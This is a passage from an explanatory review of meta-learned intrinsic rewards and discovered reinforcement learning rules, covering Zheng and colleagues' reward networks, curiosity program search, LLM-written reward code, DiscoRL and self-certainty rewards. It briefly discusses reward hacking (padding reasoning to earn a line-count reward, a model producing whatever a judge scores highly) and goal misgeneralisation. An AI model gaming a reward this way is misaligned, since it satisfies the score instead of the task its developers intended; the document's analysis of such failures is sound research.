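A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, and following the gradient through all of them would take too much computation. Zheng and colleagues therefore cut it off after five. In their four test worlds, this covers only a small part of a life:

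| World | Longest possible lifetime (steps) | Steps behind five updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empty Rooms | 20,000 | 40 |
| Random ABC | 500 | 20 |
| Non-stationary ABC | 10,000 | 20 |
| Key-Box | 500,000 | 80 |

To account for what happens after the cut-off, they trained another recurrent network, the lifetime value function V, to predict the remaining lifetime return from the history:

G_life ≈ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(history after n steps)

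The value function lets the outer loop credit an action for rewards that arrive in later episodes, but it doesn't restore the missing part of the gradient. If a reward changes the policy in a way that affects how it learns a hundred updates later, the outer loop's gradient doesn't include that effect.

The outer discount factor was 0.99, so an extrinsic reward 100 steps later has a weight of 0.37, and one 500 steps later has a weight of less than 0.01. When episodes are short, the objective therefore extends well beyond the current episode, but it doesn't weight rewards equally across the agent's whole life.

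### Curiosity that stops when the goal is found

Zheng and colleagues designed the Empty Rooms world to see whether something like curiosity would emerge. It has four rooms and one invisible goal square, which stays in the same place throughout a lifetime of 200 episodes but moves between lifetimes. The agent always starts in the same room, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal or after 100 steps.

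The learned reward led agents to unvisited places until they found the goal, then led them back to it without further exploration. Agents learned faster with it than with the extrinsic reward alone or with an added bonus for rarely visited states. That bonus and Pathak's curiosity module kept encouraging agents to explore after they had found the goal, which made it harder for them to return to it.

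The learned reward had an advantage here because training on earlier lifetimes had built in the fact that there is exactly one goal. The other methods carry nothing over from one lifetime to the next. The outer loop made 200,000 updates, each using 64 parallel lifetimes, which amounts to roughly 500 million steps of practice. The experiment shows that useful curiosity can emerge without a hand-written formula for novelty, but it doesn't show that learning the reward takes less work than writing the formula.

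### Objects, keys and a scheduled change

In Random ABC, a room of 5 by 5 squares contains three objects, A, B and C, and reaching any of them ends the episode. A lifetime lasts 50 episodes. Each object's reward is drawn anew for each lifetime, between −1 and 1 for A, between −0.5 and 0 for B, and between 0 and 0.5 for C.

The agent should try A and C once each and then stick with the better one. C is worth 0.25 on average and A is worth 0, so trying A once instead of C loses 0.25 on average. But the better of the two is worth about 0.40 on average, which is 0.15 more per episode than always choosing C, so the agent can expect to make up that loss within two later episodes.

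The learned reward produced nearly this strategy. In a lifetime with values of 0.2 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.1 for C, it led the agent to A in the first episode, to C in the second and back to A from the third. If the agent started with C instead, the reward led it to A next. The reward discouraged B throughout. The policy has no memory of earlier episodes, so the reward network has to keep track of each object's value.

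Key-Box adds a key that the agent must collect before it can open any of three boxes. Collecting the key earns no extrinsic reward, and all positions change every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states. Agents trained on the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box. Agents trained on the learned reward came close to the best possible strategy because that reward encouraged them to fetch the key first, much as the best reward in the hungry-thirsty world encouraged drinking.

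In Non-stationary ABC, one of the objects A and C is worth 1 and the other −1, and their values swap every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward turned negative for the object that was still the better choice. This made the policy less certain, so the agent recovered faster after the swap than the other agents. The reward discouraged correct behaviour because the outer loop had trained it over many lifetimes with the same schedule. Without the swap, this would presumably lower the agent's score.

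### Which parts of the method mattered

Zheng and colleagues removed parts of the method to test which were necessary. The agent performed much worse when the reward network received only the current step as input, because the network then had no record of which squares the agent had visited or what an object had been worth.

Replacing the lifetime return with a single episode's return hurt performance in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box, where an agent may have to accept a bad episode to learn something useful. The lifetime return had no such reported benefit in Empty Rooms, probably because finding the goal already increases that episode's return.

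### Knowing what to do and how to do it

According to Zheng and colleagues, a reward stores knowledge of what to do, such as reaching the better object, while a policy stores knowledge of how to do it, such as which buttons to press. They expected a reward to take longer than a policy to affect behaviour, because a new agent first has to learn from it, but to remain useful when the buttons change.

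To test this, they compared the learned reward with two methods that transfer a policy. MAML learns starting parameters from which a policy can adapt in a few updates. RL² learns a recurrent policy that adapts through its memory. When nothing about the agent changed, both policy methods performed well from the start. RL² did better than the learned reward at first, but the learned reward caught up by the end and outperformed MAML. This supports the claim that a reward takes effect more slowly than a transferred policy.

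They then changed the agent, using Random ABC for every test:

| Change | New agents with the learned reward | RL² and MAML |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left and right swapped, up and down swapped | Learned well | Did poorly |
| Four diagonal moves added | Learned well | Could not use the old policy |
| Q-learning instead of the original algorithm | Learned well | Could not use the old policy |

These results support the distinction, but the test with swapped buttons favored the learned reward. Zheng and colleagues explain that this reward depends on changes of state rather than on the agent's actions, so it stays the same whichever button the agent pressed to reach an object. The new agents also learned their buttons from scratch, so they had no earlier policy to unlearn. RL² and MAML were trained with only one set of buttons and might have adapted if trained with many. MAML's failure is more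 informative than RL²'s because MAML also keeps updating its policy with the new buttons.

The Q-learning result is stronger evidence. Singh, Sorg and their colleagues found that the best reward depended on the agent's particular limits, so a reward trained with one algorithm could have been useless for another. In Random ABC, the reward was still useful with a different algorithm, presumably because the useful knowledge there is mostly about the objects.

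Non-stationary ABC would be a harder test of whether a learned reward works with other learning algorithms. The negative rewards before each swap help because the agent's policy changes slowly, so they are suited to the learner as well as the task. An agent that learned faster might need them later or not at all. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show that learned rewards are always independent of the learner.

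### Small worlds and fixed task distributions

All four worlds are small grids, and Zheng and colleagues describe the experiments as proofs of concept. The reward network learned from a fixed set of possible tasks. Its rule in Empty Rooms, to stop exploring once the agent finds a goal, works because every lifetime has exactly one goal. If a world had a second, more valuable goal, the same rule would probably keep the agent at the first one. This would be goal misgeneralisation, even though neither the policy nor the reward network had performed badly in training. The people who choose the tasks therefore strongly influence what the reward encourages, even though they never write its formula.

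Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele (2024), in *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, measured this dependence in a more realistic setting, a simulated robot arm. They avoided the meta-gradient by treating the reward network as an agent whose actions are the rewards. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains this network to raise the return of the robot's policy, without calculating how each reward changes that policy. This avoids computing second derivatives and works with any learning algorithm, but the training signal for the outer loop can be noisier.

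Each robot had only 4,000 steps to learn its task. When the tasks differed only in details such as the position of a door or button, robots with the learned reward succeeded more often than robots with a detailed reward written by people. They did equally well on new positions. Pappalardo and colleagues also trained the reward on ten kinds of task and tested it on five other kinds, such as opening a drawer after training on closing one. The learned reward still improved the new robots' policies, but success rates were considerably lower than on the training tasks.

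The outer loop also had access to the detailed hand-written rewards during training, although the reward network received only a signal of whether the robot succeeded. People therefore still had to write detailed rewards for the training tasks.

A reward can also fail when the agent gains an ability that was absent from the outer loop. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) used search rather than meta-gradients to find a reward that helped agents on a task outside the search. But when agents received a new action that reset their internal needs and gave them reward for doing so, their average success rate during training on one of the original tasks fell from 0.83 to 0.14.

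### Bilevel variants

Later papers usually describe reward learning as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimisation inside another:

θ*(η) = the policy parameters that maximise J_in under reward η

η* = the reward parameters that maximise J_ex(θ*(η))

*Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* (Zhang, Stadie and Ba, 2020) uses this description to show that LIRPG follows the reward's effect through only one update, whereas the inner problem concerns the policy that complete training would produce.

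They train part of the policy network to respond to η directly, instead of calculating the gradient through the updates. They feed some of the reward network's weights into the policy's last layer and add random noise to those weights during training, so the policy learns to respond to slightly different rewards. The outer loop can then follow the gradient from the policy back to η without second derivatives.

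On MuJoCo tasks with their normal, frequent rewards, this method reached higher final scores than PPO, though it sometimes learned more slowly in the first half of training. LIRPG didn't improve on PPO's final scores and was sometimes unstable. LIRPG's weaker performance here is consistent with the 2018 results, because Zheng, Oh and Singh had delayed the rewards, which left more room for a learned reward to help.

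It is also unclear whether a better reward produced the new scores. Because η directly affects the policy, adjusting η to raise the extrinsic return is partly ordinary policy training on the extrinsic reward. To separate the two effects, someone could train a policy from scratch with the finished reward, as Zheng and colleagues did in 2020.

Other variants change how the outer loop calculates its updates or what it measures:

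- *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) replaces the meta-gradient with a simpler objective that brings the intrinsic and extrinsic motivations closer together.
- *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives an update for the reward that doesn't need the policy's gradient, so it can be used with any reinforcement learner.
- *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids second derivatives and applies bilevel learning to the fine-tuning of language models.
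- *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) judges a reward by how well the trained policy does in validation environments, so that the outer criterion measures generalisation directly.

A different response is to keep the formula fixed and learn only the predictions it needs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *MetaCURE*, reward an agent for experiences that help identify its current task. They train one predictor that knows which task the agent faces and another that has only the agent's experience so far:

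r_int = error without knowing the task − error when the task is known

Pure noise is equally unpredictable for both predictors, so it produces almost no reward. In a noisy part of the test world, the predictor that knew the task had an average error of 1.312, but the reward averaged −0.006. A person derived this formula, so no outer loop has to discover how to handle noise. However, the formula requires training tasks with known identities.

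### Reward shaping for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, published in July, adds a learned term to this score:

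R(x, y) = R_base(x, y) + 0.3 × Φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and Φ is a network with fewer than a million parameters. In this system, called MeRLa, Chu trains Φ on 64 groups of tasks, then freezes it before the language model's training begins.

The paper describes MeRLa as a bilevel method whose inner loop trains a language model on each task. The published algorithm doesn't do this. While Φ is learning, the language model receives no updates. Φ learns from pairs of answers with the loss

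−log [e^R(preferred) / (e^R(preferred) + e^R(rejected))]

together with terms that spread out the scores and limit the form of Φ. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7, for example, the loss is 0.47, and it falls as the gap grows. The outer criterion is therefore agreement with the preference data, and no meta-gradient measures whether a model trained on the reward gets better. This makes Φ more like a second reward model than like the reward networks in the 2018 and 2020 papers.

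Chu reports large gains for Llama-3-8B when MeRLa is added to GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt and compares their scores:

| Benchmark | GRPO | GRPO with MeRLa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions, win rate) | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 8.58 | 9.14 |
| MATH | 44.5% | 53.4% |
| IFEval (instructions that a program can check) | 74.8% | 81.2% |

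All of these figures are self-reported averages over three runs, from a single author using a single base model. The claims of 41% less training instability and no reward hacking are also self-reported. Chu cites more varied wording and higher GPT-4 scores as evidence against reward hacking, but this evidence is weak because a model can also learn to produce whatever the judge scores highly.

Chu also claims that MeRLa preserves the optimal policy because Φ is close to the potential-based form of Ng, Harada and Russell, but acknowledges that the guarantee is exact only if Φ has exactly that form, and reports a small remaining error of 0.0034. A more basic problem is that, with γ = 1, potential-based bonuses leave the ranking of answers unchanged only if every answer ends at the same potential, which the formula for Φ doesn't require. Suppose two answers have base scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and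 Φ values of 0.2 and 0.6. With MeRLa they score 1.06 and 1.08, so the ranking reverses.

If Φ satisfied the condition, it would add the same amount to every answer to a given prompt. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so the extra term would cancel out and not affect training. Any gains from MeRLa with GRPO must therefore come from changing how answers score relative to one another, which can also introduce new errors.

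## Discovered curiosity programs and learning rules

Zheng and colleagues' reward network learned when to encourage exploration, but that knowledge was stored in weights that work with only one kind of input. A network trained on a grid, for example, can't take a robot's joint angles as input. Two later projects looked for signals that transfer more widely. One searched for short curiosity programs that run in almost any environment, and the other trained a network that replaces most of the learning rule.

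### A language for writing curiosity

Alet, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-learning curiosity algorithms*, built a small programming language for intrinsic rewards. At every step, a program receives the state s, the action a and the next state s′, and outputs a number. It can combine four kinds of parts:

- neural networks that start with random weights, which the program either trains or leaves frozen
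- buffers that hold recent values
- arithmetic, such as distances, averages and variances
- losses, which the program minimises while the agent plays

Random network distillation (RND) can be written as a program with only two networks, a distance and a loss. The trained network also serves as the program's memory, because its error is lowest where the agent has been before.

The language labels each value as a number, a state, an action or a set of 32 features. When a program needs a network that takes states as input, the system builds an image network if the states are images and a plain network if they are lists of joint angles. The same program can therefore run in a picture-based maze and on a simulated robot.

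Alet and colleagues built their language for curiosity programs from components of methods that people had designed. It can express RND and Pathak's curiosity module, but not learning progress, visit counts or agents that set their own goals. The search therefore could not have found these methods, however useful they might be.

### Searching 52,000 programs

Alet and colleagues limited programs to seven operations and removed the obviously bad ones without running them. They found duplicates by giving two programs the same made-up data and comparing the outputs. They also removed programs whose loss a network could minimise without looking at its input. For example, if the loss is the square of a network's output, the network can learn to output 0 everywhere. About 52,000 programs remained.

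The researchers scored each program in a grid world where the agent sees an image of a room and can turn or move forward. The task gave no extrinsic reward, and the score was the number of different squares the agent visited in its lifetime of 2,500 steps. The researchers chose exploration itself as the outer criterion and left the search to find a way to reward it.

To save time, the search predicted each program's score from the scores of the ten most similar programs it had already tested. Programs counted as similar if they used the same operations about equally often. The predictions had a correlation of only 0.54 with the real scores, but in earlier runs, testing the most promising programs first had found 88% of the best 1% of programs after half of the candidates were tested, compared with 50% for a simple search order. Alet and colleagues therefore stopped after 26,000 programs.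 They also cut off any run that fell well behind the 625 best programs so far. The search took 32 graphics processors ten hours, or 13 GPU-days.

Most programs explored badly. Only about 0.5% were clearly better than the rest.

### The winning program, line by line

The best program, which Alet and colleagues call FAST, uses five operations. It trains one network N, which reads a state and outputs a score for each possible action:

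1. z′ = N(s′) computes the scores for the new state.
2. z = N(s) computes the scores for the old state.
3. loss = the error of z′ as a prediction of the action a that the agent just took.
4. The program adjusts N to reduce this loss.
5. r_int = ‖z′ − z‖ is the reward.

Suppose the actions are forward, left and right. If the scores are (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) for the old state and (0.1, 0.5, 0.1) for the new one, the differences are −0.3, 0.4 and 0, and the reward is 0.5. If the scores are the same in both states, the reward is 0.

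N learns which action usually brings the agent to each state. The agent therefore gets the most reward when it moves between two states that it usually reaches by different actions. This differs from rewarding a change of action, because N reflects the agent's behavior over many steps.

FAST does not measure confusion either. RND uses its prediction error as both the training loss and the reward, whereas FAST uses the error only to train the network and has a different quantity as its reward. FAST's reward therefore need not fade as the agent learns. Even a perfectly trained N can give very different scores for two neighbouring states, however often the agent has visited them.

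A separate formula reduces the influence of curiosity over time. If τ is the fraction of the lifetime that has passed and i is the intrinsic reward, the agent receives

r = [(1 + i − τ) × i + τ × r_ext] / (1 + i)

When the intrinsic reward i is 0.1, the agent receives 0.1 at the start, whatever the extrinsic reward is. At the end, it receives 0.92 for a step with an extrinsic reward of 1 and 0.01 for a step with none. But when i is 2, it still receives 1.33 at the end for a step with no extrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward's influence therefore fades as intended only when i is small, which Alet and colleagues report is usually the case. Using the formula also requires knowing in advance how long the agent will live.

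This formula also came from a search. Alet and colleagues tried 2,500 candidates, each paired with a program similar to RND, on lunar lander, a simulated landing task.

### Comparison with curiosity designed by people

Alet and colleagues ran the 2,000 most promising programs from the grid world on lunar lander and Acrobot, an arm-swinging task. Neither task uses images, and lifetimes were 15 to 20 times longer than in the grid world. Programs that had explored significantly better than average in the grid world also did well on each new task more than 90% of the time.

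They then ran the best 16 programs on two simulated robots, the four-legged ant and the one-legged hopper, for 500,000 steps. They compared these programs with three published methods (RND, Pathak's module and one that rewards disagreement among several predictors) and with weak baselines that gave the agent a constant or random bonus. The table gives the range within one standard deviation of each group's mean reward per episode.

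| Curiosity programs | Ant | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak baselines | −95 to −40 | 319 to 525 |
| Found by the search | 68 to 80 | 589 to 651 |
| Designed by people | 67 to 99 | 628 to 693 |

The discovered programs clearly beat the weak baselines and did about as well as the published methods. They beat the published methods in the grid world and Acrobot, and roughly matched them on lunar lander. But the search had selected the programs in the grid world, so Acrobot is the only new environment where they did better. Each program also had only two trials on each robot.

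The programs transferred strikingly far. One chosen in a single small room helped a robot with a different body, different sensors and a lifetime 200 times as long. By comparison, Zheng and colleagues' learned reward worked for new agents in the environment where it was learned.

### Reward code written by language models

Language models can write reward programs in an ordinary programming language, which removes the need for a special one. In Eureka (Ma et al., 2023), a language model writes reward code, receives feedback on how well agents trained with it perform on a measure supplied by people, and revises the code. Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) report in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* that Eureka's rewards matched those of human experts in many cases.

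Ahmadi and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics. A large language model, Kimi K2, wrote 50 reward functions in five rounds and received a ranked list of the results after each round. They trained a small language model with 3 billion parameters on school-level word problems with each function, alongside three fixed rewards for correct answers and proper formatting. The search took about 40 hours on one graphics processor.

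They ranked the rewards by F1, which counts both wrong answers and answers in an unreadable format against the model.

| Rewards added to the three fixed ones | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% |
| The best one | 0.787 | 64.9% |
| Five, one from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% |
| Five chosen at random | 0.047 | 2.4% |

The best reward is easy to understand. It gives 3 points for three or more lines of reasoning, 2 for two lines, 1 for one line and −1 for none, regardless of whether the answer is right. Because a model could earn this reward by padding its reasoning with empty phrases, Ahmadi and colleagues checked what the trained model wrote. They found that it wrote about six lines on average, and that its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic than its wrong ones.

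This is some evidence against padding, though the reward doesn't increase beyond three lines. The reward also stops affecting training once every answer has three lines, because a bonus that all answers share cancels out in GRPO, the training method. It probably had most of its effect early in training.

Ahmadi and colleagues conclude from the random selection that the gain came from the ranked feedback, not the number of rewards. But they drew only one random set, and it included a reward that ruins training on its own, with an F1 of 0.059. The average F1 of new rewards rose only from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth. They also ranked the rewards on the same 1,319 test questions they used to report the results. This favours rewards that scored well on those questions by chance, although this is unlikely to explain a gain of 21 percentage points.

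Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, avoid this problem by choosing rewards on separate validation tasks. They also train the model that writes the rewards, whereas Eureka's writer never changes. Their writer is a small language model that combines four hand-made scores into a formula such as

r = g₁ + g₂ × g₃/2 − g₄/3

Here g₁ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ rate its behaviour in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. Each formula trains one agent, and that agent's success rate on the validation tasks becomes the writer's reward, so the writer learns which kinds of formula tend to work.

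In a text-based household world, agents trained with the resulting reward succeeded on 65.0% of tasks of a type not seen in training, compared with 56.3% for the best hand-designed reward and 30.5% for a plain average of the four scores. The benefit was smaller in mathematics. On competition problems, rewarding only correct answers gave 59.1%. Averaging in hand-made scores for format and style lowered this to 54.9%, while the learned formula gave 60.5%.

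In all three systems, the language model writes the reward that the agent is trained on, but people choose the score used to select that reward, and the model can't change the score. Ahmadi and colleagues use F1, and Cheng and colleagues use the success rate.

### DiscoRL: predictions with no assigned meaning

An agent with a learned reward still uses a learning rule that people wrote, such as Q-learning. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) tried to learn that rule as well, including what the agent should predict. They learned the rule on simple tasks such as grid worlds, and it carried over to Atari games. A Google DeepMind team with some of the same members later scaled up the approach in DiscoRL, described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025).

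The method relies on the fact that the training target determines what a prediction means. A value function predicts the return because its target at each step is r + γV(s′). If the target were just r, the same output would predict the next reward instead.

DiscoRL agents output action probabilities and also a list of numbers to which nobody has assigned a meaning. A separate network, the meta-network, sets the targets. One cycle works as follows:

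1. The agent plays for a while, and at every step it outputs its action probabilities and its extra numbers.
2. The meta-network reads the actions, the rewards and the agent's outputs. It then produces a target for the probabilities and a target for each extra number.
3. The agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. The outer loop adjusts the meta-network so that agents trained on its targets earn more extrinsic reward.

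The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first targets are useless. Suppose that by chance it sets one number's target slightly higher just before large rewards. The agent then learns to raise that number when a large reward is near. If the meta-network can use the number to set better targets for the action probabilities, agents earn more reward, and the outer loop strengthens the connection. The number now signals that a large reward is near, although nobody designed it to.

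Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, describes the meta-network as a teacher. In his smaller version, each agent has 600 of these extra numbers.

### Training one rule on many agents

A rule trained on a single agent could suit only that agent's game, so the outer loop runs many agents at once, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. The system computes a meta-gradient for each agent and uses all of them to improve the shared network. According to Gaspard, each agent ran for 20 million to 200 million steps before a new one replaced it. The rule therefore had to work for both new and experienced agents.

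Oh and colleagues trained two main versions. Disco57 learned from 57 Atari games. Disco103 also learned from ProcGen, whose game levels change every time, and from the 3D tasks of DMLab-30, for a total of 103 environments.

Gaspard reports that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, equivalent to about 14 years on a single core. Disco57 reached its best rule after about 600 million steps per game, or 34 billion steps in all. The finished rule can train new agents without rerunning the discovery process, but few groups have the computing power to repeat that process.

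### Results on Atari and beyond

*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a third party's summary, gives Disco57 an interquartile mean of 13.86 on Atari, higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules. This measure drops the best and worst quarters of the results and averages the rest. On the usual scale, 1 is the human score.

The agents started from scratch, but the rule had been discovered on the same 57 games, so this doesn't test whether it generalises. Oh and colleagues therefore used Disco57 on ProcGen and DMLab-30, and both versions of the rule on three further games: Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat or came close to the best existing methods, and that it improved as they added more varied environments. It also worked for agents much larger than those used in discovery.

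Gaspard tested the released Disco103 on a much smaller scale, using agents that were small networks trained for 4 million steps. For the Atari games, the agents took the console's memory as input instead of the screen. He compared Disco103 with DQN, a standard version of Q-learning for neural networks, and with an untrained meta-network.

| Task | Untrained rule | Disco103 | DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
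| Acrobot | −498.7 | −97.2 | −82.5 |
| Lunar lander | −184.6 | 93.7 | 188.2 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150.0 | 219.8 | 297.1 |
| Qbert | 160.8 | 873.6 | 409.0 |
| Seaquest | 74.9 | 440.5 | 388.5 |

Disco103 won on two tasks and lost on four, and in Breakout it barely improved on the untrained rule. All four Atari games were among the environments used to discover it. The results show that the rule's advantage depends on conditions, and that a DQN from the previous decade can still beat it on small problems. They don't contradict the published results, because the agents here were far smaller and trained for far less time.

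Gaspard also tried to avoid having people choose the training games by training his own rule on 16 games generated by random neural networks. It beat the untrained rule on all 26 games he tested but did worse than DQN on all six in the table. He trained for about 1/150 as many steps as Disco57 used, so the weaker results could come from the generated games, the short training or both.

### What the predictions came to track

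After training, Oh and colleagues examined what the extra numbers had come to predict. They found that these picked up events a moderate distance in the future, including large rewards and the agent's future policy entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over its actions:

H = −Σ p(a) × ln p(a)

The entropy is 1.39 when four actions are equally likely, and 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.

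Predicting future entropy is the closest match to confusion, because it estimates how undecided the agent will soon be. But it reflects the agent's choices, not its understanding of the world. An agent in an empty corridor may spread its probability evenly across actions because they are all equally good, even if it can predict perfectly what each one will do.

The DiscoRL numbers that predict large rewards resemble importance scores. The language model in *Generative Agents* also scored the significance of events, but it did so after they had happened and on a scale that people wrote. DiscoRL's numbers predict significant events before they happen, and the only standard of significance is extrinsic reward.

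The reported findings include no signal of competence, such as an estimate of the agent's own success rate or of how fast it is improving. Such a signal may still exist, since researchers mostly find what they look for. But two of the three signals people thought of first seem to have rough counterparts in a rule that nobody designed to include them.

### Memory signals in a trained agent

An agent may also develop internal signals without an outer loop designed to produce them. In *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for such signals in an agent built on a language model. Long tasks fill the agent's context, the text it can see at once, so it sometimes needs to summarize old material or recall something no longer in view.

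Wang and colleagues collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 long runs. They used a language model to label the points where the agent needed to compress or to recall. They then recorded the agent's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers inside the network, just before its next action, and trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the labels. They did not train the agent's own model.

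The predictions were measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen point where the need exists gets a higher score than a randomly chosen point where it doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Information used | Compression | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context length and number of turns | 0.751 | 0.552 |
| Wider metadata, including the type of tool | 0.758 | 0.549 |
| Hidden state | 0.831 | 0.765 |

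Context length alone is a good predictor of compression, since a long context is an obvious reason to shorten it. For recall, length is barely better than guessing, and the hidden state is a much better predictor. A more flexible probe did not improve the results, so the information is available in a simple form. The compression signal grows stronger towards the model's last layers, while the recall signal peaks at 0.780 about midway through.

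The signals still work when the model sees much less text. When Wang and colleagues showed it only the task description and the two most recent exchanges, about a quarter of the full text, the scores were 0.776 for compression and 0.761 for recall.

Wang and colleagues stress that their claims are about prediction, not causation. The probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but the agent may not use it to decide what to do. A test could alter the hidden state in the direction the probe picks out and check whether the agent compresses or recalls more often.

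The probe may also be recovering features of the text that the labelling model responded to, rather than a need that the agent registers, because a hidden state summarises the text the agent has read and the labelling model judged the same runs. People chose the two needs before searching for them, so the study can't reveal signals that nobody thought to name.

Wang and colleagues built a controller that reads the compression signal from the hidden state and uses it to determine when to shorten the context. Because the controller is a separate program, its success shows that the signal is useful but doesn't show that the agent was already using it.

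### The price of signals nobody named

People can predict some of a named signal's failures. Anyone who knows that an agent earns reward for prediction error can work out that it might get stuck watching static on a television. The line-counting reward is just as easy to understand, and Ahmadi and colleagues knew to check for padding because they could read the code.

Even short programs can be hard to understand. Martin Schneider, who helped create the curiosity search, told MIT News that people could read the programs, but that to understand them they had to work through every variable and operation and how they change over time. Three of the 16 best programs were variants of one that uses three interlinked networks, two trained and one left random. Alet and colleagues worked out what it does only after finding it, and they thank a colleague outside the team for his idea about what it computes.

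DiscoRL has no such code to read. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, calls the workings of Disco103 an "uninspected black box" and notes that the original analysis of the predictions covered the earlier Disco57. Disco103 also carries an internal memory from one update to the next, and nobody had established what it was for.

Luo tested what the rule's memory does by resetting it to zero after every update. In Catch, a simple game with a paddle and a falling ball, he multiplied all rewards by a factor between 0.001 and 1,000. The rule trained good agents across this whole range with its memory intact, but only for factors from 1 to 1,000 when the memory was reset. The memory therefore helps the rule cope with very small rewards, at least in this game. In a small version of Breakout, resetting the memory made no such difference.

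He also transplanted memories between agents. An agent with tiny rewards scored about 0.9 out of 1 when it received the memory of another agent with tiny rewards. When it received the memory of an agent with enormous rewards, it scored 0.53 if the memory could keep changing and 0.02 if he restored the transplanted memory after every update. This fits the idea that the memory stores something about the size of rewards, but the evidence took many training runs to gather and covers only one component in one small game.

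Such tests can also mislead. When Luo reversed the controls in Catch, agents trained by Disco103 seemed to recover much better than DQN. The advantage disappeared when he gave both methods equally large stores of past experience. The difference came from how long each method kept old data, not from the discovered rule being better at handling change.

Designers can keep some decisions visible by making the agent express them as actions. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOMEM*, gave a language model a folder of files and let it choose what to write, search and read, so every memory decision appears in its log. A stronger model reviewed complete games and revised the agent's instructions and file formats, and the system kept a revision only if it increased average progress in the game. For example, the reviewer noticed thousands of duplicate entries building up in a map file for the dungeon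 game NetHack and introduced a format that removed them. The revisions raised progress in the survival game Crafter from 25% to 47%. The log doesn't record why the agent stored what it did, and those reasons can still lie in hidden states like those Wang and colleagues probed.

Learning rules can also be written as readable code. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to write complete update rules as programs, while the policy network and the rest of the training process stay fixed. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports that rules evolved in a similar way beat its own version of SAC, a standard algorithm for robot control, by a median of 39.8% over 17 tasks. The results vary widely between runs. On one pushing task, the average score was 1,825 with a standard deviation of 1,875, which suggests that some runs learned the task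 and others hardly learned it. A reader can see which quantities such a rule uses before training an agent with it, but finding out why it fails in some runs still requires experiments like Luo's.

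## A language model's confidence as its only reward

The reward searches described so far all optimised an outside measure, such as game points or the share of correct answers. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models without one. The model practises on questions with no answers supplied, and its reward depends on its own confidence. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so accuracy often rises at first, but it usually falls again with longer training, sometimes to zero.

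### Self-certainty

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, measure confidence by how far these probabilities are from uniform. With V tokens in the vocabulary, the score for one step is

KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) × Σⱼ ln(V × pⱼ)

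Here pⱼ is the probability of token j, and U is the uniform distribution. An answer's self-certainty is the average of this score over all its tokens. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Probabilities | Score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

The confidence score doesn't depend on whether the likely token is correct. It also has no upper limit, so a model can always raise it by making unlikely tokens even less likely.

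Intuitor, the method from this paper, uses self-certainty as the only reward in GRPO. The model writes seven answers to each problem, and training makes an answer more likely if its self-certainty is above the average for the seven. Zhao and colleagues (not the Absolute Zero team) used Intuitor to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The table compares this model's accuracy with that of models trained on a majority vote or on the correct answers.

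| Test | Before | Intuitor | Majority vote | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.0% | 82.6% |
| MATH500 (competition problems) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 29.9% | 34.1% |

In mathematics, Intuitor came within four points of training on correct answers, and it did much better on programming, which the training problems didn't cover. It also learned faster at first, reaching 81.1% on GSM8K after ten steps, compared with 75.8% for training on correct answers. But its final score was slightly below its score at step ten, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

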